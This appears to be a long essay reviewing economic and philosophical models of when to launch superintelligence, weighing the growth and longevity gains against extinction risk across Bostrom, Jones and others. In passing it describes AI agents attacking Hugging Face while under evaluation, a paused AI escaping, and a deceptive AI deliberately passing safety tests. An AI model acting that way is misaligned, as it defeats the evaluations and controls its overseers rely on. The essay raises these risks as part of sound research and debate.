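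Growiec and Prettner study a danger that can grow as well as persist. They define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, and they expect it to end up making society's important decisions. Consumption might then grow by 20–30% a year. In one of their scenarios, the side effects of that growth, such as pollution or new weapons, raise the chance of extinction each year. In one version of this scenario, the yearly risk keeps rising with consumption, and in another it levels off.

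Growiec and Prettner are more cautious than Jones. They find that when the benefits of extra wealth are limited and the risk cannot be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. Only unlimited benefits from wealth could change this result. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Growiec and Prettner's formula counts higher consumption as the benefit, with no separate term for longer individual lives, and Jones is also cautious about AI that brings only wealth. They differ mostly on whether AI would make people live much longer and whether the danger would pass.

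### If growth is slower, or faster

Jones chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, but in later work he is much less optimistic about the next few decades. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti argue that "weak links" will hold growth back. For example, if AI designs a drug in an hour but the trial still takes three years, patients still wait three years. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey cites figures from their paper suggesting that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become visible some time after 2100.

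A 4% gain by 2040 amounts to about 0.3% of extra growth a year. Under Jones's stopping rule, that would justify running the AI only if the yearly risk were below about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Although weak links slow growth, they would not necessarily delay the danger. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may even bring it closer, because someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link. An AI that was superb at software but ordinary at everything else might do little for growth and still help a criminal hack the financial system.

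Others think Jones is far too pessimistic about growth. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor writes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider, but expects at least 30%. For a planner with γ at 2, this disagreement matters little, because faster growth brings the economy to the point of diminishing returns sooner. At 30% growth and 1% yearly risk, the AI should run for 5.0 years instead of 4.5, and the total risk rises from 4.4% to 4.8%.

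Jones's first model also favours AI by assuming that the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024) instead lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. (EAs are effective altruists.) For a planner with γ just above 1, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in at least one other case the planner no longer switches it on. Growth without AI reduces what AI adds and raises the value of the future that extinction would destroy.

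### One planner for eight billion people

Jones's planner uses a single curve for everyone, although people differ in how much they have and how much risk they will accept. Jones expects poor people to be more willing to take the risk, because extra money benefits them more. With γ at 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption. She would want to run the AI even at a 2% yearly risk, while the average American would not.

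The direction is plausible, but the curve gives unreasonable results for people much poorer than she is. It values a year of life at 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to the American average. That value is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the average, or about $5,700. The formula therefore implies that billions of people would be better off dead, which is not credible. Jones fitted the curve to the average American, and it can't be used to estimate what risk the world's poor would accept.

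The planner also spreads the gains evenly. If AI made average consumption 55 times higher but nearly all of the increase went to the owners of AI companies, most people would face the same risk of death for a much smaller reward.

Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the choice, perhaps under pressure from rivals. These people may be unusually willing to take risks. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of the research by his Stanford institute, SIEPR, Jones says the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If the decision-makers' γ is close to 1 and everyone else's is closer to 2, they could sincerely judge a one-in-three chance of extinction worthwhile when most people would want to stop at 4%, though this wouldn't settle whether they had any right to act on that judgement.

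### What to spend on making it safer

In a later paper, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much people should spend to reduce the danger. He begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their economic activity, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that would be more than 5% of GDP a year, if the money removed the whole risk.

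In the main case of Jones's model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. Jones calculates that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for the decade, even if they care only about those now alive, and that this would leave a risk of 0.67%. He then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, usually because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

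These shares look much too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and reduce each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but income in decades, which would overstate the benefits about tenfold. With the units matched, the best amount to spend in the main case would be zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety.

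A much smaller safety programme could still be worthwhile, even if it reduced the risk only slightly. In his slides Jones suggests spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, or about $300 for each American. This would pay for itself if it lowered everyone's chance of dying by 3 in 100,000. A column in the newspaper DT Next put current spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified, so current spending would be far too low even if his figure were ten times too high. The case for spending more depends on finding safety work that reduces the risk, and economics cannot show whether such work exists.

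Besides spending money on safety, the planner could wait while researchers make the AI less dangerous. Jones says that waiting may be the best course until they can reduce the risk no further. Houlden tested a six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with an AI that would produce 30% growth. The pause was worthwhile only if extra wealth kept much of its value and either the planner discounted the future little or the risk fell by the larger amount. At best, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%. In other cases, the harm from delayed growth outweighed the benefit of added safety, and the pause lowered that value by around 0.4%.

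Houlden then let the planner choose how long to wait, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of the pause. At the slower rate, five years of waiting would cut a 1% risk to about 0.6%. He first concluded that pausing at all was rarely best. On 14 August 2025 he added a correction because his program had stopped at the best answer near its starting point and missed better ones further away. With new code, he found cases in which some pause was best, so the original results had understated the case for pausing. Both versions count only the growth lost by waiting, not the deaths during the pause that a benevolent superintelligence might have prevented.

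## Should it be built now, later or never?

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom gives most weight to the deaths that Houlden leaves out. He asks when to launch a superintelligence if the only aim is to give the people now alive the longest and best lives on average. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, and it excludes people whose existence depends on what we choose. Bostrom adopted that restriction deliberately, and it has provoked much of the criticism of the paper.

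### Russian roulette or surgery?

Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* in 2023. They think controlling a superintelligence is impossible, because it would require people to explain, predict and check the choices of something far more intelligent than themselves. They write that building even a "safer" AI would be like playing Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". They see no reason to hurry and want a pause.

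Bostrom thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison, because someone who refuses to play goes home safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small risk of dying each day. The operation might kill him immediately, but if it works he gains many healthy years. He might also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom thinks ageing puts everyone in a similar position. In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

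Surgery is the better comparison for an individual, who will die without some medical breakthrough, but it fits humanity less well, because humanity can continue indefinitely as people have children. Most people also have decades left, so they are in less of a hurry than the patient. And surgeons know from earlier patients how often an operation kills, but there is no such record for superintelligence, because nobody has built one.

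### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that success would give them about 1,400, at a healthy 20-year-old's death rate. If p is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

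By the same calculation, Anna's limit was 60%, because she expected only 100 years after success. If success added 20 years, people would be comparing 60 years with 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as ordinary ones, the limit would be 67%.

Bostrom calls a life expectancy of 1,400 years a conservative estimate because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections that kill healthy young people. But the estimate is a medical prediction and may be wrong.

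The model also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might let people live, which could make an even higher chance of misalignment tolerable. But some failures, such as permanent enslavement, could be worse than death. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good, the highest acceptable chance of failure would fall from 97% to 49%.

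An average also doesn't show who benefits. Suppose only half of humanity would get the new medicine, while the other half would still have 40 years to live. Average life expectancy after success would be 720 years, and the limit would still be 94%, even though half of humanity would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes this research lowers the risk by a constant fraction each year. At 10% a year, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two.

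Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, its continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g), or about 0.105 when g is 10%. The average number of years people have left, if the launch happens after t years, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

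The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by 1,400 years. E(t) is highest when

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If this comes out at zero or below, people should launch immediately.

With a starting risk of 20%, the expression in square brackets is 1.074. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a best wait of 0.67 years, or about eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, the expression is 2.68 and the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. This threshold equals (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), so it does not depend on the starting risk.

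When the risk is 18.6%, another year of research would lower it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about 81% of them would have gone on to long lives if the launch had happened first. Waiting would therefore also lower the average person's chance of a long life by about 2 points, which offsets the gain in safety. When the risk is still 50%, a year of research lowers it by 5 points and the deaths during that year offset only a little over 1 point of that, so waiting is clearly better.

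If the risk starts at 50%, the nine-year wait raises the average from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch. If the risk starts at 20%, the eight-month wait raises the average only from 1,120 years to 1,121. The formula gives a precise date, but missing it by a year or two would make almost no difference.

The best wait depends heavily on how fast research reduces the risk:

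| Risk falls each year by | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, for opposite reasons. If the risk falls by 90% a year, researchers finish most of the work within two years. If it falls by 1% a year, even 50 years of research would only reduce a 50% risk to 30%, and about 70% of the people now alive would have died in the meantime. On these assumptions they would do better to accept a 50% chance of immediate death. Long waits are best when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for. (One entry in Bostrom's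 own table seems to be a misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year it gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

The assumption that people would live for 1,400 years after success matters less here than in the simplest model, as long as the true figure is also very large. If they would live for a million years, the best time to launch would be when the risk has fallen to 19.2%, instead of 18.6%. But if they would live for only 60 years, it would be best to wait until the risk has fallen to 6.4%. Starting from a 20% risk, that would take almost 11 years, compared with eight months under the 1,400-year assumption.

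Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk, or shown that the risk falls steadily. It could rise for a while if companies increased AI's capabilities faster than they learned to control it.

### Patience, comfort and caution

Like Jones, Bostrom tries giving later years less weight, but he discounts them at 3% a year rather than Jones's 1%. An average of 1,400 more years of life is then worth about 33 years at full value, and an average of 40 is worth about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice what people already have. If research could not reduce the risk at all, the highest acceptable risk would be 44%, compared with 97% without discounting.

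When the risk falls by 10% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years if it starts at 50%. The effect is much larger when the risk falls slowly. If it starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Bostrom concludes that changes like this don't overturn his basic result, but that is true mainly when research reduces the risk fairly quickly.

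He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, while keeping the 3% discount. On these assumptions, people should launch immediately if the risk is 20% and wait 6.7 years if it is 50%. If life afterwards would only be longer, impatient people launch later because they care less about the distant years they would gain. If it would also be much better, impatience leads them to launch sooner because they want that life to start soon.

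The prospect of a better life can justify only so much risk in launching now. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. They can still have that life if they wait, and they are more likely to survive a later launch.

Bostrom also accounts for people's aversion to risk. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, so he makes each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before, using the same kind of curve that Jones applies to money. The best wait becomes 1.1 years if the starting risk is 20% and 8.4 years if it is 50%, which is only slightly more cautious than without this adjustment.

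The effect is small partly because the curve assumes only mild risk aversion. Bostrom sets it at 0.26, a typical value from studies of how people judge different lengths of life. Someone with that value would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining years, a gamble that many people would surely refuse too.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

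The calculations so far assume that someone could launch today, but people would first have to build AGI. Bostrom thinks safety research would speed up once they had, because researchers could study the real system in a secure setting and use its help, instead of guessing from weaker ones. In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. It would fall by almost half in the first 16 months.

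Suppose AGI is five years away, and a risk that is now 20% falls by 10% a year until AGI arrives. The best plan is to pause for 3.6 months after it arrives and launch at a risk of about 8%. But if people could have AGI immediately, they would do better to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10%. They would accept slightly more risk to get the benefits four years earlier. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before fully deploying it.

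Pastus made a similar case for finding the owl first. But the owl would be dangerous as soon as it hatched, whereas in Bostrom's models the AI cannot cause the catastrophe during the pause. That assumption is doubtful, since OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. If a paused AI could escape, reaching AGI quickly would be less attractive. Bostrom does consider other dangers during the pause, such as new biological weapons or a war over AI, and these are reasons to keep the pause short.

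Competition might also keep a company from pausing. Bostrom says the leading developers are only a few months apart, so one that stopped for 16 months would lose its lead unless its rivals stopped too.

Tests could help people decide how long the pause should last. In one version of the model, the AI's initial risk is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, and nobody knows which. Researchers test the AI each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. An AI with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. People launch quickly if the AI keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

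When AGI is five years away, as in the earlier example, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and doubles the average pause from 1.5 years to 3. In another example, where AGI is available immediately, testing shortens the average pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. People still do better on average, because they wait less when the AI seems safe. But a deceptive AI might pass every test on purpose, and the model doesn't account for that. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

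He says his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody can simply choose the launch date, and he lists many ways a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

### Who should want it sooner?

Ruth is 80 and expects to live another 10 years, while her granddaughter Ella expects another 60. Suppose the risk from launching a superintelligence is 50% now and falls by 10% a year. Under Bostrom's basic formula, Ruth should want the launch in about four months, when the risk is 48%, and Ella should want to wait almost 13 years, until it is 13%. Ruth would have only about a 28% chance of living that long.

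Ruth might still prefer to wait for Ella's sake, but Bostrom thinks such feelings roughly cancel out within families, because Ella might prefer to hurry for Ruth's sake.

Many people also think a society should give extra weight to helping those who are worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Some of them would die before a safer launch was possible. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says their people still have fewer years left to live on average.

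This depends on what counts as being badly off. Someone might think that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and that further years add little. On that view, Ruth has had her share, Ella may miss hers, and society should wait much longer. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that long life seems less valuable after 70 because old age now often brings pain, illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

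### Would it be right to kill 97% of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter on the paper noted that if a 97% chance of killing everyone can be worth taking, the same arithmetic can justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous.

Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk would be acceptable. His later models include some of the factors that the simplest one leaves out. He also said that killing people chosen by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same. A lottery would also leave the survivors with far more than the dead, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

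The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. In those models, a 20% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 20% of people. But the chance of extinction is worse if we care even slightly about later generations, because when 20% of people die, the rest can still have children.

Bostrom is right that there is a moral difference. A patient can reasonably choose an operation that will probably kill him, but that doesn't give anyone the right to kill most of a hospital ward to cure the rest. But this reply works best when the patient has agreed to the operation. The commenter is also right about extinction, and that answer shows how much the calculation depends on leaving out the future.

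### What else do people want?

People want more than long, comfortable lives for themselves. They may also want their children to be happy, the world to continue after them, or the world to make sense to them. Bostrom replied to a critic that AI could make the world easier to understand, and that people's wishes for their children are a reason to wait, while their wishes for their parents are a reason to build it sooner. He said the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis, which he has not written, of how to minimise existential risk.

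But many people now alive do want humanity to survive, and that could change the answer considerably. Suppose again that the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. People who care only about their own expected lifespans should launch after eight months, when the risk is 18.6%. Waiting ten years would shorten their expected lifespans by about 9% but reduce the risk to 7%. Someone who cared even moderately about humanity's survival might think the wait well worth it.

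Another critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. The critic imagined a medieval alchemist with a potion that had a 96% chance of killing everyone and a 4% chance of letting them all live 1,400 years. People with 40 years left would have gained 16 years on average by using it, but almost certainly none of us would exist.

Other commenters defended Bostrom's approach. One argued that delay would harm billions of real people, including the readers' own parents. This commenter said that giving full weight to everyone who might ever exist would make the people now alive count for practically nothing, and that no moral theory that implied this deserved to be taken seriously. They pointed to falling birth rates as a sign that most people care more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, but admitted that the case for speed depends largely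 on the risk being low. Another said that a person-affecting view need not be selfish, since someone could devote their life to helping others without believing in a duty to create new happy people.

These are good reasons not to let the future outweigh everything else, but they don't justify ignoring it. The admission about low risk also matters, because Bostrom's models sometimes favour launching when the risk is very high.

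Häggström objects less to the calculations than to Bostrom's decision to publish them. He calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer anyone who finds the conclusions reckless by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström blames him for examining this view first and leaving future generations for a later paper that may never appear. He also doubts that the model describes what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would think it mad to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions their consent.

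In reply to similar criticism from others, Bostrom said he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks that it may be one part of a better, more complicated view, and that philosophers often make progress by studying one part at a time. Several of his earlier papers gave great weight to future people instead.

That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and Bostrom says in the subtitle that the paper concerns existing people. But he does not always state his conclusions so carefully. In one version of the paper, he calls it "clear" that people now alive can expect longer lives if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the version he posted online for discussion, he calls this only "plausible". He also ends with practical advice that is easier to remember than the qualifications around it. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarized the paper under the heading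 "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so Häggström has some reason to worry about how people who build AI will read the paper.

### Could medicine defeat ageing first?

Bostrom's surgery comparison assumes that the patient has no other treatment. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, people could wait much longer for a safe superintelligence, because fewer of them would die in the meantime. Bostrom agrees, and says it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. Those 50 years would bring no more risk of death than 10 years do now.

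He also calculates how long the best pause would be if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI became available but before anyone launched it. Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk is now 50%, falling by 10% a year until AGI arrives. The lower death rate then lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.1. He assumes that life would be twice as good after launch, so people would eventually launch even if hardly anyone was dying.

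A commenter complained that Bostrom had never estimated how likely such a breakthrough was. Bostrom models the progress of safety research in detail, but his main results, like Jones's, assume that ordinary medicine will never lower the death rate.

Even a moderate chance that ordinary medicine will greatly extend lives would make a large difference to how much risk is worth taking. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it will give people now alive their 1,400 years, and that otherwise they will have 40. Their life expectancy without superintelligence is then 0.25 × 1,400 + 0.75 × 40 = 380 years, and the highest risk worth taking in the simplest model falls from 97% to 73%. With a 50% chance, it falls to 49%.

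Bostrom replied that better medicine would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting, but that progress against ageing has been slow so far. He suggested that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up, and saw this as another reason to pause as late as possible. The same possibility could support stopping earlier, if the AI built by then was good enough to do the medical research.

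## Does the answer change if future generations count?

A commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper asked readers to imagine that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. On a strict person-affecting view, this would be bad only for the people now alive, who might long for children or grow old with nobody young to help them. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choices, so the missing generations would be a further loss, and probably a far greater one. The commenter was confident that practically any politician would call the situation a catastrophe.

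A failed launch would kill everyone alive and prevent future generations from being born. The calculations in Bostrom's 2026 paper include only the deaths.

### What delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, worked out what the impersonal view implies about the speed of technological progress. He begins with an apparent reason to hurry, which is that stars are burning up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If minds could also run on computers, the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives per century of delay. Anyone who simply adds up happy lives, whenever they occur, might conclude that speeding up technology matters more than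 almost anything else.

Bostrom rejects that conclusion because humanity might die out before settling any of those stars. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically delay technology by only years or decades, so a delay would lose a tiny part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future would last a billion years, a one-percentage-point better chance of having it is worth ten million years. Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one point would justify a delay of over 10 million years, and that safety should take priority over speed whenever the two conflict.

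The weight given to later years matters to this argument, while the number of stars hardly does. At the 3% discount rate that Bostrom used in 2026, everything after the first century would make up only about 5% of the future's value, if all years were otherwise equally good.

Häggström calls the 2026 paper's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, but Bostrom's 2003 article already contains a short version of the same argument. It says that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk that those people die of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and so has a reason to want fast progress.

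### When humanity should launch

Waiting is also dangerous, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might end humanity before anyone launches a superintelligence. In a very simple 2021 model that Bostrom cites, Binder compares the background risk of extinction, which builds up every year, with the one-off risk of the launch. In the model, a successful launch secures humanity's future for good, a failed one causes extinction, and the only aim is to make success as likely as possible.

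Let b be the yearly background risk of extinction, and S(t) the chance that a launch after t years succeeds. The chance that humanity survives until the launch and that the launch then succeeds is

W(t) = e^(−bt) × S(t).

Another year of waiting lowers the first factor by a fraction b and raises the second by a fraction S′(t)/S(t). People should wait as long as the gain is larger than the loss, and launch when

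S′(t) / S(t) = b.

In other words, they should wait until the yearly gain in the chance of success, as a share of that chance, has fallen to the background risk. If the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, then S(t) = 1 − p₀e^(−rt). The rule is then to launch when the risk has fallen to b / (b + r), which takes

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(b + r) / b] years.

Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, and the launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, so r is about 0.105. Waiting the first year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, which is far more than the 0.1% lost to background risk. The yearly gain falls to the level of the loss when the launch risk reaches 0.001/0.106, or about 0.9%, after about 29 years.

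With the same starting risk and the same progress in safety, Bostrom's person-affecting formula gave a wait of eight months and a launch at a risk of 18.6%. People who accept different answers here can still agree about AI and about the background risk, since adding that risk to the death rate in Bostrom's formula only shortens the wait to about four months. The answers differ almost entirely because of what people count as a loss. During a year of waiting, 2.5% of the people now alive die, but humanity has only a 0.1% chance of dying out. Setting b to 2.5% in Binder's rule gives a launch after about five months at a risk of 19.2%, very close to Bostrom's answer.

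Counting later generations sometimes favours taking more risk. It did for Jones's planner, who had to adopt AI immediately or never, because refusing would have denied later generations its benefits. If people can wait, though, later generations can have both the benefits and a safer launch.

About half of the people now alive would die during a 29-year wait for that safety. As a compromise, another commenter on Bostrom's paper supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, which would mean waiting 11 years. The table combines Binder's model with Bostrom's formula for average lifespan.

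| Wait | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives and the launch succeeds | Average years left for people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 18.6% | 81% | 1,120 |
| 11 years | 6.3% | 93% | 1,010 |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 96% | 690 |

Waiting 11 years brings most of the improvement in humanity's chances, with about a quarter of the loss to people alive today. Someone unsure which moral view is right therefore has a good reason to choose something in between.

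### Humanity does not die of old age

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery doesn't hold if future generations count, because humanity, unlike an individual, does not die of ageing. Its closest equivalent to a fatal illness is the background risk of extinction. If that risk were 0.1% a year, humanity would survive for another 1,000 years on average. A patient with that long to live, whose operation was becoming 10% less dangerous every year, would be foolish to have it immediately.

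The risk from nature alone is much lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1-in-870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If nothing else threatened us, Binder's rule would give a wait of at least 93 years. Weapons and engineered diseases presumably add much more risk than nature, but nobody has a long enough record to measure it.

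### Do people who may never exist have a claim on us?

If humanity died out, the people who would have been born later would never exist to miss anything, so it is hard to say who would have been wronged apart from those killed. Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who would live in constant agony, but they don't think a couple who decides not to have a child wrongs the happy child they could have had.

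But ignoring everyone whose existence depends on our choices leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone would accept. As Bostrom explains in a note to the 2003 article, any action with a large effect on the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and so who is born. Imagine that a government buries nuclear waste cheaply, and 300 years later the waste leaks and poisons a town. Under a safer policy, different people would have lived there. The victims would never have existed without the cheap policy, so if their lives are still worth living, it has not made them worse off. On the strict view, their illness therefore gave the government no reason to choose differently.

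The example shows that future people's suffering matters if they exist, but not that we should make sure they exist. Someone could consistently hold that we must not poison later generations but have no duty to create them. That person might still choose to wait longer than eight months because they want humanity to continue.

### What if the world is already dangerous?

The 29-year wait depends heavily on the background risk being low. If that risk were 1% a year, the best wait would be about 8 years and the launch risk 8.7%. Above about 2.6% a year, launching immediately is best, even at a 20% risk. Someone who expects civilisation to destroy itself soon can therefore care deeply about future generations and still be in a hurry. The same is true of a government that fears its own destruction more than humanity's, since it may use its own yearly risk in place of the background risk.

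Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity's long-term survival more likely. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends on how advanced technology is, and humanity has to get through the dangerous stages to reach safer ones. A stage with a 1% yearly risk carries a total risk of 39% if it lasts 50 years, but 22% if people get through it in 25. Stopping forever at any risky stage would make extinction certain eventually. They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, so the danger may rise for a time and then fall.

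This is a convincing argument against freezing all technology, but a much weaker one against delaying superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that some danger comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it, and that hurrying may not reduce that danger. For their simplest result, they also assume that all technologies speed up together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace while other technology accelerates, and humanity's chance of survival falls to zero. Binder's model resembles that example, because safety research reduces the launch risk at its own pace. People could sensibly hurry to develop vaccines, which lower the background risk, and use the time they gain to make a later launch safer.

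A high background risk also weakens the argument of *Astronomical Waste*. Harris's *Summary*, an outline of a paper by David Thorstad, reports Thorstad's finding that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. If humanity faced a 0.1% yearly risk for ever, it could expect only 1,000 more years. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of 10 years, compared with Bostrom's figure of 10 million. Bostrom's figure holds only if the danger almost disappears at some point. A benevolent superintelligence might bring that about, and Binder assumes that it would, but no one has shown this.

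### Could a pause last for ever?

Humanity could also lose most of its future by never launching a superintelligence. Bostrom worries that a pause could become a "permaban", and he suggests this might happen in two ways without anyone intending it. People might keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting off the cold water. Or the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with decades left to live, so each new group would have its own reasons to wait.

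Binder's rule can include this danger if we assume a permanent ban is as bad as extinction. Suppose each year of waiting carries a 0.5% chance that the pause becomes permanent. Adding that to the background risk gives 0.6% a year, and the best wait falls from 29 years to about 12.

But a ban is rarely as bad as extinction, because later generations can lift it. A 200-year ban would be terrible for people alive today who hoped for longer lives, but it would take very little from a billion-year future. Bostrom also thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single country or international body controlled the decision. He notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

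The greater danger may be the organisation that enforces the ban. Bostrom warns that the powers needed to stop AI development everywhere could push the world towards totalitarian rule. If such a regime could never be removed, it would be an existential catastrophe even without AI. This is a reason to limit the powers of any body that enforces a pause, and to decide in advance what evidence would justify ending the pause.

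### Could AIs be worthy heirs?

Häggström mentions "AI successionists", who favour AIs replacing the human race. They can draw on the impersonal view, since it is hard to say why happy lives should count only if they are human. Bostrom's larger 2003 estimate counted simulated minds, and he defined an existential risk as a threat to intelligent life originating on Earth, which could include AIs. If an AI killed everyone and then founded a flourishing civilisation, the impersonal view might imply that most of the future's value had survived.

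This possibility changes the best launch date less than one might expect. If there were a 50% chance that AIs which replaced us would create a future as good as the one we would have had, a failed launch would lose half as much on average. In Binder's model, people should then launch after 22 years instead of 29, at a risk of 1.9% instead of 0.9%. If the chance were 90%, they should still wait about 7 years.

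A 50% chance also seems generous. An AI that had escaped its makers' control might pursue only something like a high score, and might fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI has experiences, let alone good ones, and a delay would give people time to find out. Killing eight billion people would be a terrible wrong even if happier beings took their place. People who hope that AIs will one day flourish can hope for a successful launch instead, because a benevolent superintelligence could create flourishing AIs without killing anyone.

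## May anyone impose this risk on people who have not agreed to it?

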